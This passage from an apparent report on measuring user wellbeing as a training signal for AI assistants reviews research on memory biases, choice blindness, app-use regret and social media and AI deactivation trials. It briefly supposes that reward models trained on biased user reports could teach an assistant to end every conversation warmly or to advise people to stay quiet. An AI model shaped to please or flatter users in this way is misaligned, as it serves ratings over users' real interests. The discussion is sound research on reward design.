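Retrospective wellbeing depends on memory, and people can remember a longer ordeal as the milder one. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen towards the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

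Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices by the peak-end rule. People judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and they give little weight to its duration. In an earlier experiment, participants read discomfort ratings supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The ratings add up to 15 for the first series and 19 for the second, but the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the first and 6 for the second.

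The effect also appears in hospitals. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes at the end. The gentler ending reduced pain in the last three minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 compared with 4.9), although their total pain was about the same. Across patients, remembered pain correlated most strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56), followed by pain at the worst moment (0.44) and in the final minutes (0.33), and had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.10).

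A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the peak-end effect was large, robust and stronger than the effect of duration. Evidence from daily life had been mixed, partly because many studies were small. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) combined four samples with 1,889 people, who reported how they felt several times a day for four weeks and then looked back on the period. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced the later judgements, but the size of this influence depended on how the researchers worded the question. A 2026 paper on patient trust, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, cites research in which the peak-end effect weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, after which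 people relied more on general knowledge about what such events are like. Waiting a month before asking may thus replace one distortion with another, since Dana could rate a holiday by what she thinks of holidays in general.

Neglect of duration is a serious weakness in a signal meant to replace engagement, because in the models of self-control, much of the harm is time that people did not want to spend. If Dana watches ten clips one evening and forty on another, and the best and last clips are equally good both times, she may remember the two evenings as about equally pleasant. Training an assistant on such memories would do little to teach it to save her time, and might teach it to end every conversation warmly. The company could reduce the problem by asking about time separately. Students in the cold-water experiment correctly judged, on average, that the long trial had lasted longer,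 though they made little use of this when they chose.

### Defending a choice after making it

Reflective endorsement requires people to know what they chose and to have some idea why. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this by showing 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included suspicions voiced later. They justified the faces they had rejected with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the ones they had chosen, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called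 this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar study of moral opinions, using a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just written. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the task that supplies data for reward models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and on four trials each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's link with the morning star to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

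Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran two computer experiments with 64 people in total, measured their pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. With colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of swaps at once and later identified 83% of those they had let pass. With black-and-white faces, they objected to 60% and later identified only 29% of the rest. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened at swaps they did not mention at the time. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. However, the researchers had explained the trick before handing out the sheet, so some identifications may have been guesses. In the experiment with faces, about a third of the pairs participants picked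 had not been swapped.

Wu replies that it makes no difference to training whether someone misses an error or notices it and says nothing, because the recorded answer is the same. It does matter for the remedy, since a company could encourage reluctant users to object, but this wouldn't help those who hadn't noticed the error. Choice blindness is also weaker evidence about ordinary ratings than Wu suggests, because on a real platform nobody swaps the answers, and the company records the user's choice before asking for reasons. The experiments do undermine the idea that a company can check whether Dana endorses something by asking her to explain why, since she could give a good explanation whether or not she endorses it.

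People also come to like what they have chosen. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate the products again. They tended to raise their rating of the one they had chosen and lower their rating of the other, especially when the two had been close. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if preferences stayed the same. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals which product a person already preferred, so a second rating will tend to agree with the choice anyway. Later experiments that corrected for this problem still found an effect of choosing. When people are misled about what they chose, the effect may be brief, at least for faces. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study from Singapore, found that people's preferences moved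 towards the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, but the change lasted for minutes and had gone when the researchers tested again days or weeks later.

Rationalisation would make an assistant's suggestions look better than they were. If the assistant nudges Dana towards one of two similar flats and she feels the choice was hers, she may endorse whichever one she took. The company would then conclude that the assistant had judged her taste correctly, even though she would have endorsed the other flat too.

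### What hindsight adds

Immediate ratings have their own errors, because they are partly forecasts and people are often wrong about how they will feel. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. They expected a large difference, but former assistant professors who had been through the decision reported a much smaller one. Gilbert and Wilson argue that this happens because people overlook their ability to adapt and focus on the event, forgetting how much of life will go on as before.

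Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this forecasting error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Someone asked how she would feel if she lost her job may describe how she would feel about the loss itself. If she is later asked how she feels in general, her answer also reflects the rest of her life. In their experiments, people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately when both questions were about the same thing. Gilbert and Wilson maintain that the bias remains after this correction. Whatever its size, people who report how they feel now don't have to make a forecast.

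Later reports can also contain facts that did not exist or were unknown at the time. A user cannot know on first reading whether a piece of code will crash next week, and Dana could not have known how her partner would reply, however carefully she thought about it that evening. Access to such facts is the strongest reason for collecting hindsight feedback, and it applies best where the facts bear on whether the advice was sound, as with the code.

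In the colonoscopy trial, patients who remembered the procedure as worse were less likely to have another one over the following five years or so, whereas the pain they had reported during it did not predict whether they returned. Of those who ranked it as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% had another colonoscopy, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Remembered pain therefore predicted behaviour better, but it was not necessarily a better guide to the patients' interests, since someone who avoids a useful examination because of a distorted memory may be worse off.

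### What averaging removes

When a company averages reports from millions of users, some of the errors in them will cancel out. One user answers after a bad night's sleep and another after good news, and one remembers a conversation as better than it was while another remembers it as worse. If these errors are independent of each other and of what the assistant did, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the average of 25 ratings would typically be off by 2.5 / √25 = 0.5 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.025.

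Much of the luck in outcomes will also average out if each user's luck is independent of the others'. If a thousand users ask for a raise on the same advice, their reports will show roughly how often it works. But if an assistant tells a million people to buy shares and the market crashes the next month, they will all regret it, and the company will learn little more about the quality of the advice from a million reports than from one. It would need reports from many months. Averaging does not correct the weights that people give to outcomes either, so the tip that bankrupts one user in twenty would keep its high score.

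Collecting more responses does not reduce systematic bias. The gentler ending lowered patients' ratings by half a point, and a trial with a million patients would only have measured that half point more exactly. A bias that affects every response equally does little harm in training, because only the differences between scores matter. Biases do damage when they favour one kind of response over another, such as a warm ending over an abrupt one or advice to keep quiet over advice to act, because the reward model learns these preferences as though they reflected what users want.

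Errors in close comparisons also do more harm than errors in clear ones. Wu trained reward models on human comparisons after deliberately reversing 30% of them. The reward signal remained largely intact when Wu reversed the clearest comparisons, but almost disappeared when the closest were reversed. Rationalisation can also distort close comparisons the most. Real users would not get every close comparison backwards, so this test exaggerates the damage, but it gives companies a reason to check the reliability of close comparisons separately instead of relying on an overall accuracy figure.

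More data can make a biased signal look more trustworthy. In the raise example, a million next-day reports would put the average score for asking very close to −0.4, with hardly any uncertainty, and the assistant would still advise people to say nothing.

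## Experience sampling and day reconstruction

Many of the errors psychologists find in the laboratory arise when people summarize a period from memory. Experience sampling and day reconstruction rely less on memory. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at intervals in daily life to report what they are doing and feeling. In day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how each one felt. Both methods cover ordinary life, including evenings when people stay on their phones too long.

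### Prompts through the day

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), a German study of everyday desires, shows how experience sampling works. The researchers gave BlackBerry devices to 208 adults in and around Würzburg, most of them students, and lost the data from three of them. Each device signalled seven times a day for a week. Its software divided 14 hours of the day into two-hour blocks and chose a random moment in each, so participants could not tell when the next signal would come. If someone did not respond, the questionnaire closed after 15 minutes.

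At each signal, participants said whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they chose its type from a list, rated its strength and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. In a random 60% of cases, they also said where they were and who was with them. The researchers limited these extra questions because people who find a questionnaire tedious may stop reporting desires.

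Participants completed 92.2% of the questionnaires. They received €20 at the start and cinema passes worth €15 if they answered more than 80%. A company that sent its users seven unpaid questionnaires a day would get far fewer answers. If Dana ignores them whenever she is absorbed in a feed, the company will mostly get her answers from evenings when she is not absorbed.

### Reconstructing yesterday

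Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced day reconstruction in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) as a less burdensome alternative. Participants first write a diary of the previous day as a series of episodes, such as having breakfast or driving to work, and note when each one began and ended. *As cold as a fish*, a personality study that used the method, explains that participants know nobody else will read the diary. For each episode, they then report what they were doing and rate how strongly they felt each emotion on a list, from 0 to 6.

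Working through the day in order helps people recall particular moments instead of guessing how such days usually feel. They still rate each episode from memory, so the peak-end rule may apply within an episode. But the method corrects for duration neglect, because participants report the times of each episode and researchers weight its rating by its length. If Dana rates three hours with a friend at 4 and one hour of scrolling at 0, her average is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 3. If she scrolls for three hours and sees her friend for one, her average is 1, even if she remembers the two evenings as much the same.

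The 2004 study collected reports from 909 employed women in Texas, who described an average of 14.1 episodes each, covering 15.4 hours. They gave intimate relations and socialising some of the best ratings and commuting the worst, and they felt better watching television than looking after their children. The results closely matched established findings from experience sampling. However, the comparison used group averages, so it could not show whether the two methods agree about how an individual woman felt at a given time.

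*A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2010) tested the agreement more directly by having 94 working women use both methods for the same hours. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between women's scores on the two methods ranged from 0.58 for stress on a working day to 0.90 for happiness on a day off. Day reconstruction is therefore a fair substitute for comparing people's happiness, but it may be worse for tracking one person's ups and downs. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments* that it was still unclear whether the methods were interchangeable for that purpose.

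### Asking again two weeks later

For *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2007), Krueger and Schkade had 229 employed women in Texas reconstruct two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. Each session took 45 to 75 minutes, and the women earned $150 for completing both. The main measure was net affect, the average of three positive feelings minus the average of three negative ones, weighted by the length of each episode.

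Women's net affect on two Wednesdays, two weeks apart, correlated at 0.64. Their answers to a standard life satisfaction question correlated at 0.59, although life as a whole should change less over two weeks than individual days do. Household income, for comparison, correlated at 0.96. Krueger and Schkade suspect that people answer the satisfaction question after a hasty review of their lives, so whatever is on their minds at the time can influence their answers.

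Averages for activities were much more stable than scores for individuals. Across 22 activities, the averages on the two days correlated at 0.96.

| Activity | Average net affect, first Wednesday | Average net affect, second Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxing | 3.68 | 3.91 |
| Watching television | 3.42 | 3.35 |
| Looking after children | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Using a computer at home | 2.75 | 2.54 |
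| Shopping and errands | 2.55 | 3.18 |
| Commuting | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| Working | 2.07 | 2.02 |

Krueger and Schkade calculated that only about 1% of the 0.64 correlation for individuals arose because women did similarly pleasant things on both days. Most of the rest came from lasting differences between people, since some women were more cheerful than others whatever they were doing. These differences make a wellbeing score repeatable but do not show which activities, feeds or replies were good for anyone. A company that trained on raw scores would partly be rewarding its system for having cheerful users. It would do better to compare each user's reports with that user's average.

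### Desires that people failed to resist

In the Würzburg study, participants reported feeling a desire about half the times they answered a signal, for a total of 7,827 desires over the week. About 47% of these conflicted at least mildly with another goal. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires and acted on 48%. They acted on 70% of the desires they did not try to resist and 17% of those they tried to resist.

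*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), a second paper from the same data, breaks the results down by type of desire. The 638 desires to use media were mainly for television, video and the internet.

| | All desires | Media desires |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength (0 to 7) | 4.08 | 3.65 |
| Average conflict with other goals (0 to 4) | 1.08 | 1.32 |
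| Participants tried to resist | 42% | 23% |
| Participants acted on the desire despite resisting | 17% | 42% |

Media desires were thus weaker than average, yet people gave in to them more often when they tried to resist. A likely reason is that a screen was usually within reach, so acting on the desire took almost no effort. However, the 42% figure is based on only about 150 attempts to resist, and the study took place before short videos became common on phones. The figure may also understate how often people gave in, because the study counted anyone who held out until the signal and yielded an hour later as having resisted.

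The only desire people failed to resist more often than media was the desire to work, at a slightly higher 43%. Someone who means to take the evening off but answers emails instead has failed to resist a desire, but she may be glad the next day that she did. A training signal based on failed resistance would count her evening and Dana's late night with the clips as the same kind of mistake.

People who report little struggle are also hard to interpret. Hofmann and colleagues found that people with more self-control reported fewer conflicts and tried to resist less often. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) notes that such people are not necessarily better at resisting in the moment. They seem to arrange their lives so that they face less temptation. Someone who has given up trying to limit her phone use would also report few attempts to resist it, so researchers need the question about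 conflicting goals to distinguish her from someone with more self-control.

### Regret over a single session

Someone who notices a conflict beforehand may feel no regret afterward, though the conflict is a reason to expect it. Other researchers have asked about regret directly, just after people close an app. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues did this in 2021 with 29 Android users in South Korea, nearly all students. Their software recorded which part of an app participants were using, such as Instagram's search page or direct messages. After some sessions, it showed them a timeline of the parts they had used, with a request to tap any they regretted.

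The prompt appeared at most once every three hours for each app and each of three ranges of session length, and then only half the time. It disappeared after five minutes so that the answers would capture only immediate regret. Participants answered 4,069 of 4,246 prompts (95.8%).

| App | Sessions with an answer | Share regretted at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 945 | 41.9% |
| Facebook | 603 | 33.2% |
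| YouTube | 663 | 22.0% |
| KakaoTalk (messaging) | 1,858 | 18.1% |
| All four | 4,069 | 26.5% |

In 60% of the regretted sessions, participants regretted only part of what they had done. They seldom regretted sending messages, searching or posting, and more often regretted looking through stories, recommended posts and news. Instagram showed suggested posts on the same page as its search box, so people who came to look something up ended up browsing those posts. A company that recorded only one rating per session would wrongly count the search as regretted along with the browsing.

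What people regretted also changed as sessions went on. Early on, they tended to regret checking accounts they followed and finding nothing new. After ten minutes, they mostly regretted recommended videos and posts, which never ran out. People can therefore regret even a ten-second visit, and a feed designed only to shorten sessions would not prevent that regret.

Several studies have found that time spent is a poor guide to regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kai Lukoff and colleagues that covered 86,402 sessions of app use. A session's length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. It mattered more whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots, in which people felt the most regret when they had no particular intention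 or strayed from the one they had.

Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 regular social media users for a week and collected ratings of 1,445 sessions. After each session, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent less or more time than intended. Regret correlated at 0.20 with session length and at 0.48 with the gap between intended and actual time. When a statistical model included both, the estimated effect of length halved, while that of the gap hardly changed. For example, Dana is unlikely to regret watching a 40-minute documentary if she planned to watch it, but she may well regret spending ten minutes on something when she meant to spend one.

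That comparison is probably biased in favor of the gap, because participants reported the gap in the same short survey as their regret. Someone who feels bad about a session may conclude that she stayed longer than she meant to. The phone measured the length of the session, so her mood could not affect that measurement. A fairer test would be to ask her, before the app opens, how long she intends to stay, though the question might make her leave sooner.

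Average regret was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61) and lowest for LinkedIn (1.70). But YouTube ranked third of four in the Korean study, so researchers cannot yet treat such rankings as fixed properties of the apps. People regretted night sessions more than daytime ones, even after accounting for the night sessions being longer. They may also have regretted sessions more when they had come from an app they used for work, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

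Participants also rated how meaningful each session was, and these ratings correlated only weakly with regret (−0.18). Many sessions must therefore have been neither regretted nor very meaningful. A feed trained only to avoid regret could fill up with content that leads to such sessions.

Predicting regret without asking would be useful, but it is difficult for people whose history is unknown. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on phone records from before each session, such as the time of day and earlier screen time. When given two sessions from a new person, who regretted only one of them more than usual, the model ranked them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model could learn from a person's own earlier ratings, it reached 70% for only five of the 21 participants.

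### How many reports are enough

Reliability is the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences and not from noise. Suppose that a single report of regret has a reliability of 0.4. If the total variation is 1, real differences account for 0.4 and noise for 0.6. Averaging ten reports leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise by ten, to 0.06, so the reliability of the average is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 0.87. In general, if r is the reliability of one report, the reliability of an average of k reports is

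kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Reports averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A company can easily get ten reports about a person or a product, because Dana can rate ten conversations and ten users can rate the same version of an assistant. But it can get at most one report about the fourth draft of Dana's angry message, which the assistant wrote once, for her alone. If the true scores of two replies differ by one standard deviation of true scores across replies, the better reply will get the better score about 72% of the time with one report on each, and about 97% of the time with ten.

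The assumed 0.4 also depends on whether the company wants to distinguish between users or between sessions. In the 2026 study, only about 20% of the variation in regret came from lasting differences between people. One report therefore has a reliability of about 0.2 for identifying users who generally regret their sessions, and it takes 27 reports to reach 0.87. Participants supplied 69 each on average, so a week was long enough. For comparing sessions, the useful information is in the other 80% of the variation, mixed with noise.

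Here too the errors have to be independent, and they aren't if all ten reports come from the same bad evening. Krueger and Schkade point out that errors that persist from one occasion to the next also make a measure look more reliable than it is.

A reward model can partly make up for the shortage of reports by pooling similar replies. From many thousands of single reports, it could learn that people regret watching recommended clips at midnight more than messaging friends. It would need far more data to learn which of two similar clips Dana will regret, or which sentence in a draft was unnecessary.

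### Undone tasks, repeated questions and slow changes

People choose when to open an app, and whatever leads them to open it may also cause the regret. Participants in the 2026 study said they most regretted sessions in which they were putting off something unpleasant, and often knew this at the time. If Dana scrolls to avoid a tax return, she may regret the hour however good the feed is, because the tax return is still undone. Comparing her sessions only with each other controls for her general tendency to regret things, but not for having a tax return to do that day. Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning what people use and sampling their days as usual, as one trial of going without AI has done.

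Answering prompts can also change how people behave and feel. Cho and colleagues kept their prompt short for this reason, yet participants said that the breakdown of their use made them more aware of it and gave them fewer excuses. One called it a "numerical quantification of slacking off". Neither of the session studies had a comparison group that used the apps without prompts, so it is unclear how much of the regret came from the questions. If a company asked users every evening and reported regret fell over a month, the product might have improved, or users might have become more careful or learned that answering "no" dismisses the question. The company could find out by randomly varying how often it asks.

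Both session studies collected ratings of particular sessions only while the regret was fresh. The prompts in Korea disappeared after five minutes, and Ahmed and colleagues discarded answers that came more than an hour after the session. Within that hour, regret was no higher or lower in later answers than in earlier ones. But Cho and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys a video and regrets it hours later, when an assignment is still unfinished. Ahmed and colleagues also asked participants at the end of each day how much they regretted that day's phone use, but researchers cannot link a single rating for the whole day to a particular session. Day reconstruction covers the whole previous day, so it could capture delayed regret and link it to an episode if researchers asked about regret.

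Neither method is well suited to detecting harm that builds up over months. Suppose Dana slowly gets worse at writing difficult messages herself, and this lowers her daily rating by 0.01 points a week on a seven-point scale. A week-long study could not detect the change. After a year it would amount to about half a point. But if a single report is typically off by 1.3 points, the difference between two monthly averages of 30 reports each is typically off by about a third of a point, so the decline would be hard to distinguish from chance in Dana's ratings alone. The company could see the decline clearly across thousands of users, but without a comparison group it could not tell whether the assistant caused it.

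## Trials that take social media or AI away

A company can create the missing comparison group with a deactivation trial, which pays randomly chosen users to give up a product for days or weeks while similar users carry on. Researchers compare how the two groups feel at the end. The difference includes effects that users never noticed and so could not report as regret.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which people left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports trials with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 presidential election, run by a larger team that included two of the same researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same design with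 ChatGPT in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

| Trial | Treatment group stopped for | Comparison group stopped for | Payment for stopping (treatment, comparison) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 24 hours | $102, nothing | 1,661 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | 1 week | $150, $25 | 19,857 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | 1 week | $150, $25 | 15,585 |
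| ChatGPT and other assistants, 2026 | 14 days | 1 day | $80, $5.71 | 625 |

### How researchers get people to stop

In the 2018 trial, the researchers asked 2,743 Facebook users for the smallest sum they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer then revealed an offer. Anyone whose price was below the offer had to deactivate and received the full offer, while everyone else kept using Facebook without payment. Under these rules, people do best by answering honestly. Suppose four weeks of Facebook are worth $80 to Dana. If she asks for $120 and the offer is $102, she misses a deal that would have left her $22 better off. If she asks for $50 and the offer is $60, she has to give up Facebook for $20 less than it is worth to her. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) includes an Instagram version in which people accept or refuse each sum on a list, knowing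 that any of them may be the real offer.

The offers were also random. About a third of the users were offered $102 and nearly all the rest $0, so whether someone who asked for less than $102 stopped using Facebook depended only on chance. The comparison had to leave out the 39% who asked for more, who may be the people who get the most out of Facebook or those with the strongest habit.

The comparison group also stops, but only briefly, which makes both groups feel that they are in a study about quitting. If the comparison group gave up nothing, its members might lose interest and drop out, or guess that the researchers expected them to be less happy. In the 2020 trials, everyone left for the first week, so the researchers measured the effect of five additional weeks off. If a single week off has lasting benefits, the trials understate the effect of leaving.

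Some participants use the platform after agreeing to stay off it. In 2018, researchers checked participants' public profile pages and found that accounts were inactive 90% of the time in the treatment group and 2% of the time in the comparison group. In 2020, 15–20% of the people asked to stay off the platform used it on a given day, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. Researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in wellbeing by the difference in use. For example, if the Facebook groups' wellbeing differed by 0.052 standard deviations (SD) and the treatment reduced use by 87%, the estimated effect of stopping completely would be 0.052 / 0.87 = 0.060 SD.

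This correction assumes that being in the treatment group affects people only by changing how much they use the platform, but the payment could also make them happier. Among participants in the 2018 trial, an extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 SD more wellbeing, so the $102 payment probably had little effect beyond a brief lift in mood.

### Four weeks without Facebook

People who left Facebook in the 2018 trial gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family, and less time on other websites and social media. They also followed the news less and knew slightly less about it, a drawback that a company looking only at mood would miss. They spent 8 fewer minutes a day on news than the comparison group, which spent 52, and scored 0.14 points lower on a ten-question news quiz, where the comparison group averaged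 7.26. An index that combined the quiz with attention to the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations.

In Allcott and colleagues' Facebook trial, an index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved most (0.12 SD), and happiness rose by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish, so dropout is very unlikely to explain these results. The overall effect was much smaller than the estimate of about 0.23 SD that the researchers calculated from the correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing before the trial. Some of that correlation probably arises because unhappy people use Facebook more.

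The survey asked people to look back over the previous four weeks, so it mainly measured retrospective wellbeing. The researchers also texted participants a daily question about their current or very recent feelings, and participants answered 92% of these questions. Their answers improved by 0.01 to 0.06 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. The text-message answers may have been too noisy to show a small gain. But when participants answered the survey, they may also have judged their month without Facebook partly by their opinion of Facebook. A company that trained on such judgements would be training partly on that opinion.

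The same doubt applies to answers to a direct question about the break. About 80% of the treatment group said deactivating had been good for them. Their average rating was 2.3 on a scale from −5 to 5, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The comparison group, which had stopped for only 24 hours, gave that day an average of 1.9, although their most common answer was that it had made no difference. A day off is very unlikely to do nearly as much good as a month off, so much of the approval may come from a general belief that breaks from Facebook are healthy.

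About a month after the trial, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which averaged 53 minutes. Among iPhone owners who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8% and could have been due to chance, so some of the apparent change may have been in what people reported rather than in how much they used the app. Nine weeks after the trial, 5% of the treatment group still had inactive accounts, compared with 2.5% of the comparison group.

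### What a month away does to the price

The median price for the first four weeks was $100. After Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users, the average was $180. They also asked participants twice to price the following four weeks, at the start of the trial and after the first month. Between the two questions, the treatment group's price fell by about $14, or 14%, relative to the comparison group's.

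The treatment group revised its price more than the comparison group did, which suggests that people had not correctly predicted how a month without Facebook would change them. They had apparently either overestimated how much they would miss Facebook or failed to foresee that they would come to want it less. Their later judgment therefore drew on information they had lacked earlier, as a user's does after learning that a piece of code has crashed.

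The sums people ask for are easy to influence. Right after hearing they would get $102 for the first month, people in the treatment group asked for considerably more to stay away for a second. Some said eight weeks would be much harder to arrange than four, but the researchers think the $102 also gave people an idea of what to ask for. The 14% fall is more trustworthy than these sums because it compares two answers given after that offer, but it would be an overestimate if the offer's influence wore off during the month.

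Most people thus said that leaving had been good for them, but wanted a substantial payment to do it again. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or the prices better measure welfare. The price someone asks can reflect benefits that a mood questionnaire misses, such as seeing photographs of a cousin's baby or keeping in touch with a charity group, and a person may reasonably accept slightly worse moods in return. But habit can also raise the price. A company that wants to serve users' considered interests can't choose between the two measures based on which is easier to collect.

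### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

For the 2020 trials, Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Fewer than 1% of these people completed the study. Participants had to use the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop using it for $25 a week. The team included Meta employees, but the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

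The surveys asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had examined across the project.

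These effects are small. Averaged over the three feelings and both platforms, the gain was equivalent to 3.8% of people changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improve wellbeing by about 0.27 SD on average.

The effects may differ between groups. The Facebook gain came mainly from people aged 35 and over. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for younger men and for older users of either sex were less than half that size and indistinguishable from zero. The Instagram pattern fits a widespread worry about young women, but the team had not planned these comparisons in advance and also looked for differences by other characteristics. The differences between groups were only borderline statistically significant, so another trial would need to confirm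 them.

According to tracking software on some participants' phones, people who left Facebook used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day but reduced their total app use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, and all of that time went to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with whatever people opened instead, such as TikTok, YouTube or a web browser, rather than with time away from the phone. Its small effect could mean that Instagram does little harm, or that the apps that replaced it do nearly as much. The same problem arises in the economic models, where the value of a session depends on what the user would otherwise have done.

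### Why other trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The results ranged from a gain of 0.02 SD to one of 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from trials with about 150 participants. The average, which gives larger trials more weight, was 0.11 SD.

In a trial of 150 people divided into two equal groups, a difference normally has to be about 0.32 SD or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, the result will usually not be significant, and any significant estimate will be at least five times too large. Without other refinements, a trial would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD.

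Recent meta-analyses of these trials have reached different conclusions. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. In another meta-analysis, Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues found that restricting use slightly improved wellbeing. Critics including Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson's analysis mixed breaks of several weeks with very short ones, in which people might feel the discomfort of stopping but not the benefit.

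The disagreement is mostly about whether the average effect is zero or slightly positive. A gain of 0.06 SD is consistent with many small trials finding no effect. Since the two 2020 trials had far more participants than the seven earlier ones combined, they are the best guide to the size of the effect, at least for adults willing to leave a platform before an election for a modest payment.

Blocking more of a phone's functions may have larger effects. In 2025 Noah Castelo and colleagues reported a trial with 467 participants in which an app blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still make calls, send texts and go online on a computer. Their mental health and wellbeing improved, and so did their performance on a test of sustained attention, which doesn't rely on self-report, although trying harder can affect the score. However, the block removed maps, email,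 news and games as well as social media, so it is even harder to tell which product was responsible.

### When people want everyone to leave

A trial that takes one person at a time off social media cannot show what would happen if everyone left together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied both cases in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions, with real money at stake.

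| What would happen | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and other students stay | Asks for $55 | Asks for $47 |
| She leaves after researchers have offered the other participants money to leave | Asks for $39 | Asks for $37 |
| All participants at her university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

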